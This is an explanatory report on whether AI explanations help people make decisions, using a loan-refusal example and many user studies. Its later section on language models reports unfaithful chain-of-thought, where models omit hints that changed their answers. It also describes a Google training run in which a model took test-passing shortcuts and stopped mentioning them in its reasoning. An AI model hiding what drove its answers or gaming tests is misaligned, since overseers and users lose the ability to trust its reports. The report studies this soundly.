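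Numerical explanations can still lead people to trust a model when it is wrong. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with help from a model, and showed some of them how individual features had affected its output. They counted how often people gave up a correct first answer for the model's wrong one. Seeing the system as more transparent was directly linked to fewer of these mistakes. But it was also linked to more trust in the model's competence and to a feeling that the model was responsible for the decision, both of which were linked to more mistakes.

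These opposing effects could explain why so many experiments find an average effect close to zero. The evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the effect of explanations themselves, because the researchers assigned explanations at random but only measured trust and responsibility. People who trust a model more may differ in other ways.

### Was there anything to gain?

Guo and colleagues argue that many of these experiments were unlikely to show a benefit, however good the explanations were. They first prove that an explanation can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has the features and the prediction. The explainer computes the explanation from those two things, so it adds no information about the outcome. An ideal decision-maker who knew that an applicant had an income of 30, debt of 45 percent, one missed payment and a score of 35 would learn nothing more from the shares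 about whether the applicant will repay.

Real loan officers can't draw every inference from the information they have, so an explanation may still help them use it. Guo and colleagues propose estimating how much an explanation could help before running an experiment. Suppose 60 percent of applicants would repay. Approving everyone would then be right 60 percent of the time. If the best possible use of the file is right 80 percent of the time, the file can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points, with or without an explanation.

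Officers may already be getting most of those 20 points. Suppose an ideal analyst who saw only the officers' decisions, and knew how reliable they were, could be right 78 percent of the time. Any explanation could then recover at most 2 points, so an experiment that finds no effect is weak evidence about the quality of the explanation.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to Bansal's earlier experiment with the book and beer reviews, and to one Lai and Tan published in 2019, in which people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The table shows how much explanations changed accuracy. For the book and beer reviews, the comparison is with people who saw the prediction and its confidence.

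| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted by LIME | +10 points |
| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted at random | +7 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 |

For the book and beer reviews, nearly all the explanations added almost no information about the right answer to what people's own decisions already reflected. Most people can tell whether a review is positive by reading it. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the disappointing result. People were much worse at spotting fake hotel reviews, so there was more room for help.

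The hotel result is a good reason not to conclude from the beer reviews that explanations are useless, but the row for random highlighting makes it less encouraging. Randomly chosen words can't help anyone identify fake reviews, yet highlighting them produced most of the gain that LIME did. The most likely reason is that any highlighting made the model look more credible. The model was far more accurate than the participants, so they did better by following it more. An increase in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that people learned anything from an explanation, and researchers should also test a meaningless explanation for comparison.

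The method is also of little use for assessing harm. If a written explanation persuades someone to accept a wrong diagnosis, the harm comes from how the person responds to it, and an estimate of the available information can't predict how strong that response will be.

### Reasons to explain other than accuracy

Almost all of these experiments count correct decisions. Haag points out that this leaves out, among other things, how long decisions take, how much effort they require, and what people learn over time. The meta-analysis excluded experiments in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, although that may be a good time to learn from them.

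Explanations may also help by making people more confident, but the evidence for this benefit is hard to interpret. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it explained its predictions, but their diagnoses were no more accurate than with the predictions alone. The added confidence is useful only if the dermatologists were underconfident before.

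A better goal is for people to be confident when they are right and doubtful when they are wrong. Xu and colleagues found that primary care doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations than with no AI. But this comparison is misleading in the same way as the earlier one, because the prediction alone might account for some of the improvement.

The refused applicant needs an explanation for a different reason than the officer does. If the missed payment on file belongs to someone with the same name, the applicant can object only if they know that it counted. Correcting one file would hardly change the officers' average accuracy, but it would matter a great deal to the applicant. Explanations can also help developers find faults in a model, even if they don't improve users' decisions. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project was worth finding even if a readable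 model never helped a doctor with an individual patient.

These are good reasons to provide explanations, but each needs its own test. A lender that wants applicants to catch errors could plant some in test files and count how many people find them. It can't assume that people will look. Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* describes research by Chan, finding that people sometimes prefer not to see an explanation if it would make their decision harder or more uncomfortable.

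### Keeping the judgments separate

If people are bad at telling good advice from bad, another option is not to show them the advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and a model judge each case independently. If they agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the model's answer, breaks the tie.

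Suppose each loan officer is right 70 percent of the time, the lender's model is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The final decision is correct in three situations:

| First officer | Model | Second officer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Not needed | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.560 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168 |

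The procedure is right in 82.6 percent of cases, which is better than either the officers or the model alone. The lender needs a second officer for 38 percent of applications. If the officers were right only 51 percent of the time, the procedure would be right in 66 percent of cases, and the lender would do much better using the model alone.

Berger and colleagues tested the independent procedure on 10 existing datasets, including ones on skin cancer, faked videos and predictions of rearrest. It was more accurate than showing people the model's advice in all 10, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. Four of the datasets also included advice with explanations, in 16 different forms. The independent procedure was more accurate than 11 of these, about equal to 2 and less accurate than 3. All 3 were in the dataset of fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51 percent of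 the time.

The procedure's advantage came from cases where the first person and the model disagreed. When the model was right, people who had already given their own answer switched to the model's only 34 percent of the time, while a second person who hadn't seen the model's answer agreed with it 71 percent of the time. The procedure's main weakness is that it does worse when the model is wrong, but this mattered less because the models were right 77 percent of the time overall. People who had answered correctly rejected the model's wrong advice 80 percent of the time, but the second person disagreed with it only 47 percent of the time. People and models evidently tend to find the same cases difficult, so their mistakes are less independent than in the loan calculation.

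The comparison also favours the independent procedure because it uses a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, while the people with advice worked alone. Some of the benefit may come from having another person. Berger and colleagues also calculated the results by pairing decisions that people had already made, so nobody has yet shown that the gains would hold in a busy office, where the second officer would know that a case was disputed.

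A lender could test this without giving up explanations. The officers would decide before seeing the score or the shares, and the lender would send the applicant the explanation afterwards.

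## What should an explanation interface show, and to whom?

The explainer returns −5, −9 and −11 for the refused applicant, regardless of who will read them. The lender still has to decide whether to show the loan officer and the applicant these numbers, a sentence based on them, or something else.

### What people want from an explanation

In 2019 Tim Miller published an influential review, for AI researchers, of earlier work in psychology and philosophy on how people explain things to each other. One of its main conclusions was that people want contrastive explanations. People who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened rather than something else they expected (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*). The event is called the fact, and the expected alternative is called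 the foil.

The officer, for example, may be thinking of yesterday's applicant, who also earned 30 but had debt of 30 percent and no missed payments. That person scored 55 and got a loan. With yesterday's applicant as the baseline, the Shapley shares for today's refusal are −9 for debt, −11 for the missed payment and 0 for income, since both applicants earn the same. Choosing a baseline therefore also means guessing what the officer expected, and an explainer that always uses someone earning 40 may not answer the officer's question.

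Miller also concluded that explanations are selective and conversational. People pick one or two causes out of many, leave out what the listener already knows, and expect follow-up questions. In the 1970s, MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands let users ask simple follow-up questions. Selection is riskier when software does it, because a cause that is unimportant to one listener may matter to another. An explanation can leave out income when the officer is comparing the two applicants, but today's applicant might want to know that a higher income would have helped.

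In 2020 Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 designers who worked on AI products and compiled a bank of questions that users ask, such as "why", "why not" and "what if". In question-driven design, a team finds out which of these questions its own users have before choosing an explanation method. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) similarly matches displays to users' needs. It recommends feature attributions for users who want to know why a model made a prediction or to confirm a decision. It also describes CheXplain, a tool that shows normal and abnormal chest X-rays because doctors said they often decide by comparing the two.

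### One refusal, three displays

The officer might see the shares as a bar chart:

| | Points | |
|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant | 60 | |
| Missed payments: 1 | −11 | ▇▇▇▇▇▇▇▇▇▇▇ |
| Debt: 45% of income | −9 | ▇▇▇▇▇▇▇▇▇ |
| Income: 30 | −5 | ▇▇▇▇▇ |
| This applicant | 35 | |

The officer can quickly see from the chart that every feature counted against the applicant. But the chart doesn't show the interaction between debt and the missed payment. If the missed payment turned out to be a mistake, an officer who reads the chart as a list of possible gains would expect the score to rise by 11 points, when it would actually rise by 14.

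The applicant might get a sentence or two:

> We refused your application mainly because of a missed payment and the level of your debt. You would have qualified if your debt had been 26 percent of your income instead of 45 percent.

This explanation is true and gives the applicant something to act on. It leaves out income and every other route to approval. It also leaves out how close the decision would have been without the missed payment, which matters to anyone who thinks the lender has the wrong record.

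The third display is a what-if form, where the applicant changes the numbers and sees the new result. It could expose faults in the model, such as the extra points for missed payments at very low levels of debt. But the form gives no reason for the original refusal, and applicants learn only about the changes they think of trying.

The form's input boxes also affect whether its answer is right. An applicant who enters an income of 41 and leaves debt at 45 percent will see a refusal, although someone who earned 41 and still owed the same amount as before would qualify. A form that asked for the amount owed and calculated the percentage itself would give the right answer.

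### Different users, different needs

Research on other systems also suggests that people want different explanations when they hope to change the result. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) tested explanations for automated buildings, such as "The meeting room door is locked because it is before 8:30 a.m." People preferred causal explanations like this one when short of time or not very interested, but preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation.

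Patients may resemble loan applicants in this respect. The news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations of diagnoses. Both groups valued accounts of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals, possibly because patients want to know what could make a difference, while physicians want to check the diagnosis against medical knowledge. However, people imagining an illness may want different things from people who have it.

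Clinicians also focus on different things from the people who build their tools. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know what to do with an output during their normal work, whereas the experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures. An interface designed by the experts alone could easily leave the clinicians' questions unanswered.

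"Clinician" is too broad a category. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a specialist examining the gut with a camera may need to see where the lesion is and which features point to a different diagnosis. A pathologist may need to trace the result to visible evidence in the tissue. A patient needs to know in plain language what the result means, how certain it is and whether it changes the options. The review adds that patients should be able to tell the algorithm's estimate from the doctor's recommendation. Loan applicants have a similar interest in knowing whether a person made the final decision.

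Users' needs can also change with experience. Rahman (2026) concludes from qualitative research on clinical tools that explanations are critical when people first decide whether to trust a system but matter less once they know how useful it is. An officer who has seen 5,000 bar charts may be better served by a display that appears only when a case is unusual.

### Why satisfaction is a poor guide

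The easiest way to choose between displays is to ask people which one they like. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* had 63 surgeons and physicians decide about blood products for surgery with help from a model. They rated whether they would like to use the system frequently on a five-point scale, and the average was 2.97 when it showed only a result, 3.63 when it added SHAP values and 4.08 when it also added a clinical interpretation. These ratings are useful to a company that wants doctors to adopt its software, but doctors could give the same ratings to a system that misled them.

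In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 88 percent of 33 physicians agreed that an AI system should explain its diagnosis. The physicians rated a box drawn around the suspicious area plus a written report as the best format. But half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across all the formats tested.

Explanations can also affect trust more than evidence of accuracy does. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate their trust in AI systems described in 16 short scenarios. Explainability had an effect of 0.63 and stated accuracy an effect of 0.10. The exact ratio means little because it depends on how much the accuracy figures differed between scenarios. The participants also didn't have to act on their ratings. Even so, the result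 is a reason not to treat higher trust as proof of a better explanation.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed people photographs of meals, and a simulated AI system predicted whether the fat content was above a certain percentage. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of meals the system classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

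In one experiment, 183 people predicted the system's answer. Researchers often use this as a proxy task, a substitute that is easier to study than real decisions. In a second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them were shown the system's answers and explanations.

| | Similar photographs | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred, when predicting the system's answer | 62% | 38% |
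| Preferred, when making the decision | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A company that relied on the proxy task would have chosen the photographs. One that asked people which explanation they preferred after the real task would have chosen the ingredients, even though these left people worse at catching mistakes. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

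The researchers then watched 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud, and this time 8 preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made people examine the explanations more carefully. The sample was tiny, but this is a problem for companies that test their interfaces by asking users to think aloud.

### Testing whether people understand

Oregon State University's team in the DARPA programme measured understanding instead of satisfaction. In a 2019 experiment, 124 people watched a program play a simple strategy game and then described how it made decisions. One group saw saliency maps, which showed the parts of the game that most influenced the program. Another saw bars showing how much of each type of reward, such as points for damaging an enemy, the program expected from each possible move. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

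Neither the maps nor the bars were clearly better. Only people who saw both understood the program significantly better than people who saw neither. The two displays give different information, since the maps show which parts of the input influenced the program and the bars show the gains it predicted.

The team had more success when it changed the procedure, adapting the after-action review that the US Army uses to learn from exercises. People say what they expect the program to do, watch what it does, and then work through what happened, why, and what should change. In a study published in 2022, people who followed this procedure were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault in a game-playing program as people who did not.

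Participants in that study only had to find faults, so it offers little evidence about an officer with 40 applications to process. It would apply better to the lender's monthly review of its model, where a reviewer could write down how a missed payment should affect the score before looking. The reviewer might well notice that a missed payment raises the score when debt is below 10 percent.

### Language models as narrators

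Many people find bar charts of SHAP values hard to read, so developers have started using language models to put the values into words. Software places the SHAP values in a prompt with the features and the predicting model's output, and the language model writes a short text. The language model has no part in the prediction, so this task is different from explaining its own answers.

For the loan, the language model might write that a missed payment lowered the score by 11 points, debt lowered it by 9 and income by 5. The lender can check those numbers automatically. It is harder to check a claim the model adds, such as "missed payments suggest that you are struggling with your budget", which sounds reasonable but doesn't come from the shares. With only three features, the lender could avoid this risk by inserting the numbers into a fixed sentence.

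People and automated graders have given such texts high marks for clarity. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether good texts also help with decisions. Their model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned each prediction and its SHAP values into at most six bullet points. Similar texts had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for quality in earlier tests.

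In this experiment, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 took the place of human readers and made 2,730 judgments. They were always given the features and the prediction, but only sometimes the SHAP values or the text. In each comparison below, they had the SHAP values in both conditions, and only the text differed.

| Task | Correct without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the prediction was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
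| Say how the prediction would move if an input changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks, with or without texts | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a sound prediction as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a prediction from distorted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference is significant. For that task, the researchers had altered the earlier weeks' figures so that cold weeks looked low and warm weeks looked high. The texts described the SHAP values accurately, but those values came from the false data. Judges who read the texts called more predictions reliable in both of the last two rows, which suggests the texts made them less suspicious in general.

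Another test gave some judges a text written for a different week. On a five-point scale, the judges' average confidence was 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence. This slightly overstates the data, because the increase with the wrong text narrowly missed significance. In the first task, too, adding the text did not raise confidence significantly above the level reached with the SHAP values and the model's error statistics.

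Human readers could respond differently, and both language models are well behind those of late 2026, which may be better at noticing odd data. The results for the first three tasks are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. But the failure with distorted data is plausible at the lender. If a clerk typed a debt of 450 percent instead of 45, a narrator could write a fluent paragraph about the applicant's very high debt. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing the reader a separate warning about unusual inputs before the text.

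### Getting people to check

Overreliance means following the model's output when it is wrong. Explanations can increase it, as the experiments with skin photographs showed. One remedy is to make people think before they accept the answer. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of doing this with 199 people. Some had to make their own decision before seeing the system's, some had to wait for its answer, and some saw its answer only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy mental effort also benefited more than others.

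Contrastive explanations might also make people think, because they address what a person was probably going to choose. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 628 people, who chose the best of seven types of exercise for fictional characters. A simulated AI system, which was right 71 percent of the time, suggested an answer. The explanation compared that suggestion with the wrong answer people were most likely to choose, which the researchers predicted using a second model trained on ordinary people's choices. They compared the two exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, and GPT-4 put the differences into words. If the system suggested running and most people would have chosen Pilates, the explanation might say that running does more for a character who wants to lose weight.

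Everyone also answered five questions without help before the main task and five more after it, so the researchers could see what people had learned.

| Help during the main task | Correct during the task | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 32% |
| Suggestion and ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Suggestion contrasted with the likely human choice | 56% | 47% |
| Own choice first, then a contrast with it | 57% | 43% |

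People learned significantly more from contrasts with a predicted choice than from ordinary explanations, and they were not significantly less accurate during the task. The comparison with people who had no help is less reliable, because the researchers excluded low scorers only from the groups that had help. They also tested learning minutes after the task, so the learning may not have lasted.

The contrasts did not reduce overreliance. In every group, people followed the system between 54 and 59 percent of the time when it was wrong. Even deciding first didn't help, perhaps because the explanation then gave reasons against the person's own choice. Another likely reason is that whenever the system was wrong, the researchers contrasted its answer with an even worse one, which gave people little reason to look for a third. These explanations are therefore a promising way to train people, but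 the experiment provides no evidence that they protect against mistakes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) instead attribute overreliance to the effort of checking an answer, which they argue people weigh against what they stand to gain. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated system suggested the way out of a maze. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money people could earn by being right. On hard mazes, an explanation that was easy to check reduced overreliance, because following a marked route takes less effort than solving the maze.

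*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. Anyone can verify a marked route through a maze by checking whether it hits a wall. The shares of −5, −9 and −11 show how the model reached 35, but an officer can't use them to verify that the applicant would fail to repay.

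This is a convincing account of why so many experiments find little benefit, but a better loan screen could still help the officer check the applicant's file, even though no one can check in advance whether the applicant will repay. If the bar for the missed payment opened the record behind it, with the date, the amount and the name on the account, checking would take a few seconds instead of a phone call. The officer could then catch a payment that belonged to someone else, though not an error in the formula.

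### Learning whether the advice was right

Most experiments never tell people whether their decisions were correct, so they can't learn when to trust the model. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis to see whether the lack of feedback mattered. Participants in a typical study judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice. Only 10 studies included any groups that learned the right answer after each case.

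The measure was how people and AI together performed against whichever of them did better alone, in standard deviations:

| Studies with explanations | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback on outcomes | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Without feedback, people who saw explanations clearly did worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better. With feedback, they probably did somewhat better, though the interval includes zero. In studies without explanations, there was no evidence that feedback made a difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations point people to the relevant features, and that feedback then teaches them when to trust the model.

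None of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others. The 10 studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having easier tasks or weaker models. These figures also don't compare explanations with a prediction alone. Alufaisan and colleagues made that comparison and told participants after every case whether they had been right, but found no significant benefit from the explanations.

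Feedback is also hard to provide in lending. An officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have. The lender could train its officers on old loans with known outcomes. Every officer would see the score and the shares, but only half would be told the outcome after each case. The lender has no outcomes for people it refused, so the officers would get better practice at spotting bad approvals than bad refusals.

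## Can a language model explain its own answers?

Suppose the lender drops its formula and gives each application to a language model, with instructions to approve or refuse and to say why. For the refused applicant, the model might write:

> I recommend refusing this application. The applicant has missed a payment and already owes 45 percent of income, which leaves little room for another loan.

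The loan officer gets a decision and reasons for it in the same paragraph. Because one model produces both, the lender no longer has a separate explainer that it can inspect, test or replace. There is hardly a separate interface either, since the officer reads the model's own text.

The lender also has no SHAP values or record of rules like MYCIN's to check the text against. The model produces its reasons the same way it produces its recommendation, by predicting words, so the missed payment may not have affected the refusal.

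### Reasoning, rationales and summaries

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because each new word depends on the earlier ones. If the model has just written that debt above 40 percent is too high, it is more likely to refuse the loan. But something else in the loan file can also influence the answer directly, without appearing in the trace.

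A rationale comes after the answer, as when an officer sees only "Refuse" and asks the model why. The rationale can't have influenced the recommendation, which the model had already given. It may be accurate, but it may also be a justification the model would have written for any refusal.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) write in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of the traces instead of the actual traces. If a trace mentions what determined the answer but the summary omits it, the summary misleads the user even though the trace was faithful.

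### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers usually test a model's written reasoning by adding something to the question that should not affect the answer. Suppose a model approves a loan application every time the lender runs it, but rejects it once the lender adds a note that the branch manager would refuse it. The note changed the answer, so an explanation that mentions only the applicant's debt leaves out the cause.

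In 2023 Turpin and colleagues used this method on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they added hints, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The hints changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them, so a model can write a sensible chain of steps that leaves out something that decided the answer. But companies had not yet begun to train models specifically to reason at length, so the result might not have applied to later models.

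In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two of the later models on multiple-choice questions, using six kinds of hint. They counted how often the reasoning mentioned the hint when it had changed the answer. Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space did not explain the omissions.

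If the manager's note had swayed the model, an officer relying on such a trace would usually not find out. But this doesn't mean that three quarters of a trace is false. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, but it may need the written steps to complete a long calculation, and those steps are then more likely to show how it reached the answer.

The rates also vary a lot between models. Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of cases for the worst model and 89.9 percent for the best. The training method and the company behind the model predicted the rate better than the model's size did. These figures are inexact because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall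 rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Another of Young's results matters more to ordinary users. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in the reasoning about 87.5 percent of the time, but in the final answer only about 28.6 percent of the time. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer will seldom learn about the hint.

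Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for it in models' responses to ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For example, a lender could ask whether applicant A is a greater risk than applicant B, and then whether B is a greater risk than A. If the model answers yes both times, citing A's debt and then B's income, something other than those reasons is probably producing the yes. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

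### How training can hide a shortcut

Training can also make the reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's post about one of its newest models, describes a training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts. The model takes a shortcut when it gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

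*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During the run, words about shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

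In a comparable run where the training procedure had no access to the reasoning, shortcuts continued to appear in the model's reasoning about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and Google did not use it for any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Most of the shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning at the end of training.

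The Anthropic experiments show that a model's reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. Google's run shows that training can make such omissions more common while the behaviour gets worse. A lender could easily cause the same problem by training its model further and marking down any explanation that mentions the applicant's postcode. The model might stop using postcodes, or it might keep using them and write about debt instead. The explanations would look the same either way. Dragan and Popa give Google's run as an example of why the company does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

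### Shape puzzles and law-school questions

An unfaithful explanation can still help someone make a decision if its argument is sound. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments to test whether written explanations help. The participants were university students with a background in science or technology, and they earned money for each correct answer.

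In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. For each puzzle they answered alone, then saw a model's answer, then saw an explanation. They could change their answer each time.

| Stage | Correct | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

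All of the improvement came from seeing the answer, and the explanation made people more confident but no more accurate. However, these figures combine two kinds of explanation. In half of the experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained its answer in words, and in the other half a specialised image network gave its answer with a heatmap. A group of 27 is also too small to rule out a modest benefit from the explanations.

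The second experiment used the same type of puzzle but divided 100 students into five groups of 20. Those who worked alone got 24.6 percent right, and the four groups with a model's answer got between 53.5 and 60.5 percent. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the model's probability for each option made no significant difference. People who read Claude's explanations accepted 84 percent of its correct answers but corrected only 16 percent of its mistakes, the lowest correction rate of the four groups, though the differences between groups were not quite significant.

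The third experiment had a very different result. Eighty students, again in groups of 20, answered ten logic questions from an American law-school entrance test with help from ChatGPT-5. Cohen and colleagues chose the questions so that the model got six right and four wrong.

| What people saw | Correct overall | Accepted the model's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
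| Answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations used its correct answers more and caught more of its mistakes. They were the only group to beat the model's own score of 60 percent. Each group had only twenty people, but the 24-point gap is large and statistically significant. Every group had help, so the experiment can't show whether the answer alone was useful. Bansal and colleagues got a different result in 2021, when explanations for questions from the same kind of test helped people no more than the model's answer alone.

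Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit the law questions because those questions are also in words. If the model writes that an option confuses a cause with an effect, the reader can check this against the passage. A sentence about rotating triangles is harder to use, because the reader has to turn it back into a picture. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer.

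The explanations also differed. An older model wrote the ones for the puzzles, and it struggled to count shapes, so the researchers sometimes put the counts in the prompt. They asked it for a few lines of logic behind the best choice, but asked the model explaining the law questions for a short comment on every option. Someone who reads a comment on each option may recognise the right one even when the model has picked another.

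That difference alone could account for much of the gain. Cohen and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effects of the task, the model and the type of explanation. A new experiment could do so fairly easily if, for both tasks, it showed some people comments on every option and others a comment on only the chosen one.

### Persuasion and false trust

Written reasons can also make people follow a model without helping them judge it, as GPT-4's reasons did with the screeners at MIT Solve. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether this depends on how persuasive the text is. Their experiment resembles the one by Alufaisan and colleagues, and some researchers worked on both. The 320 participants, recruited online, guessed either whether someone had a high income or whether a secondary-school student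 would pass a course. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

GPT-4o gave its prediction first and its reasons afterwards, so its explanations were rationales. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

None of the texts significantly changed people's accuracy. But people followed GPT-4o more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, and much of the increase came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong. The effect tapered off with the extreme texts, and people took longer to decide, although Marusich and colleagues had expected people to follow the model more as the text became more persuasive. The exaggerated and manipulative language in the extreme texts may have made readers suspicious. A company can therefore increase reliance on its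 model with an ordinary explanation, without using sales talk.

Palod and colleagues chose answers that people would find hard to check themselves. They recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge answers to physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

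| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The table supports this only weakly for the one-sided argument and not at all for the trace. People who saw the trace accepted far more right answers and no more wrong ones. The researchers define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and it was highest, at 47.3 percent, among people who saw no explanation.

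Arguments for and against an answer look most promising when mistakes are serious, because people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference of 7 points could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT-5's comments on the law questions may have helped for a similar reason, since they also discussed the options the model had not chosen. The lender could try asking its model for the best case both for approving and for refusing each applicant.

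People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to where the text had come from. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83.0 percent of the time, compared with 56.5 percent for the trace. But DeepSeek-R1 had produced the answer, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the argument after being given that answer.

### Plain steps or a plan

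A company that shows the model's reasoning also has to choose a format. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats in a study of 50 people. The problems involved arithmetic, factual questions and logic, and GPT-5 wrote all the texts. In a loan decision, for example, plain steps would go through the applicant's file and end with a recommendation. A plan would first list what to check and then check it. Another format would divide the problem into smaller questions, such as whether the applicant can afford the repayments, and answer them in order.

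The researchers used only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then planted one error in some of the texts. People had to pick out the faulty step or report that there was no error.

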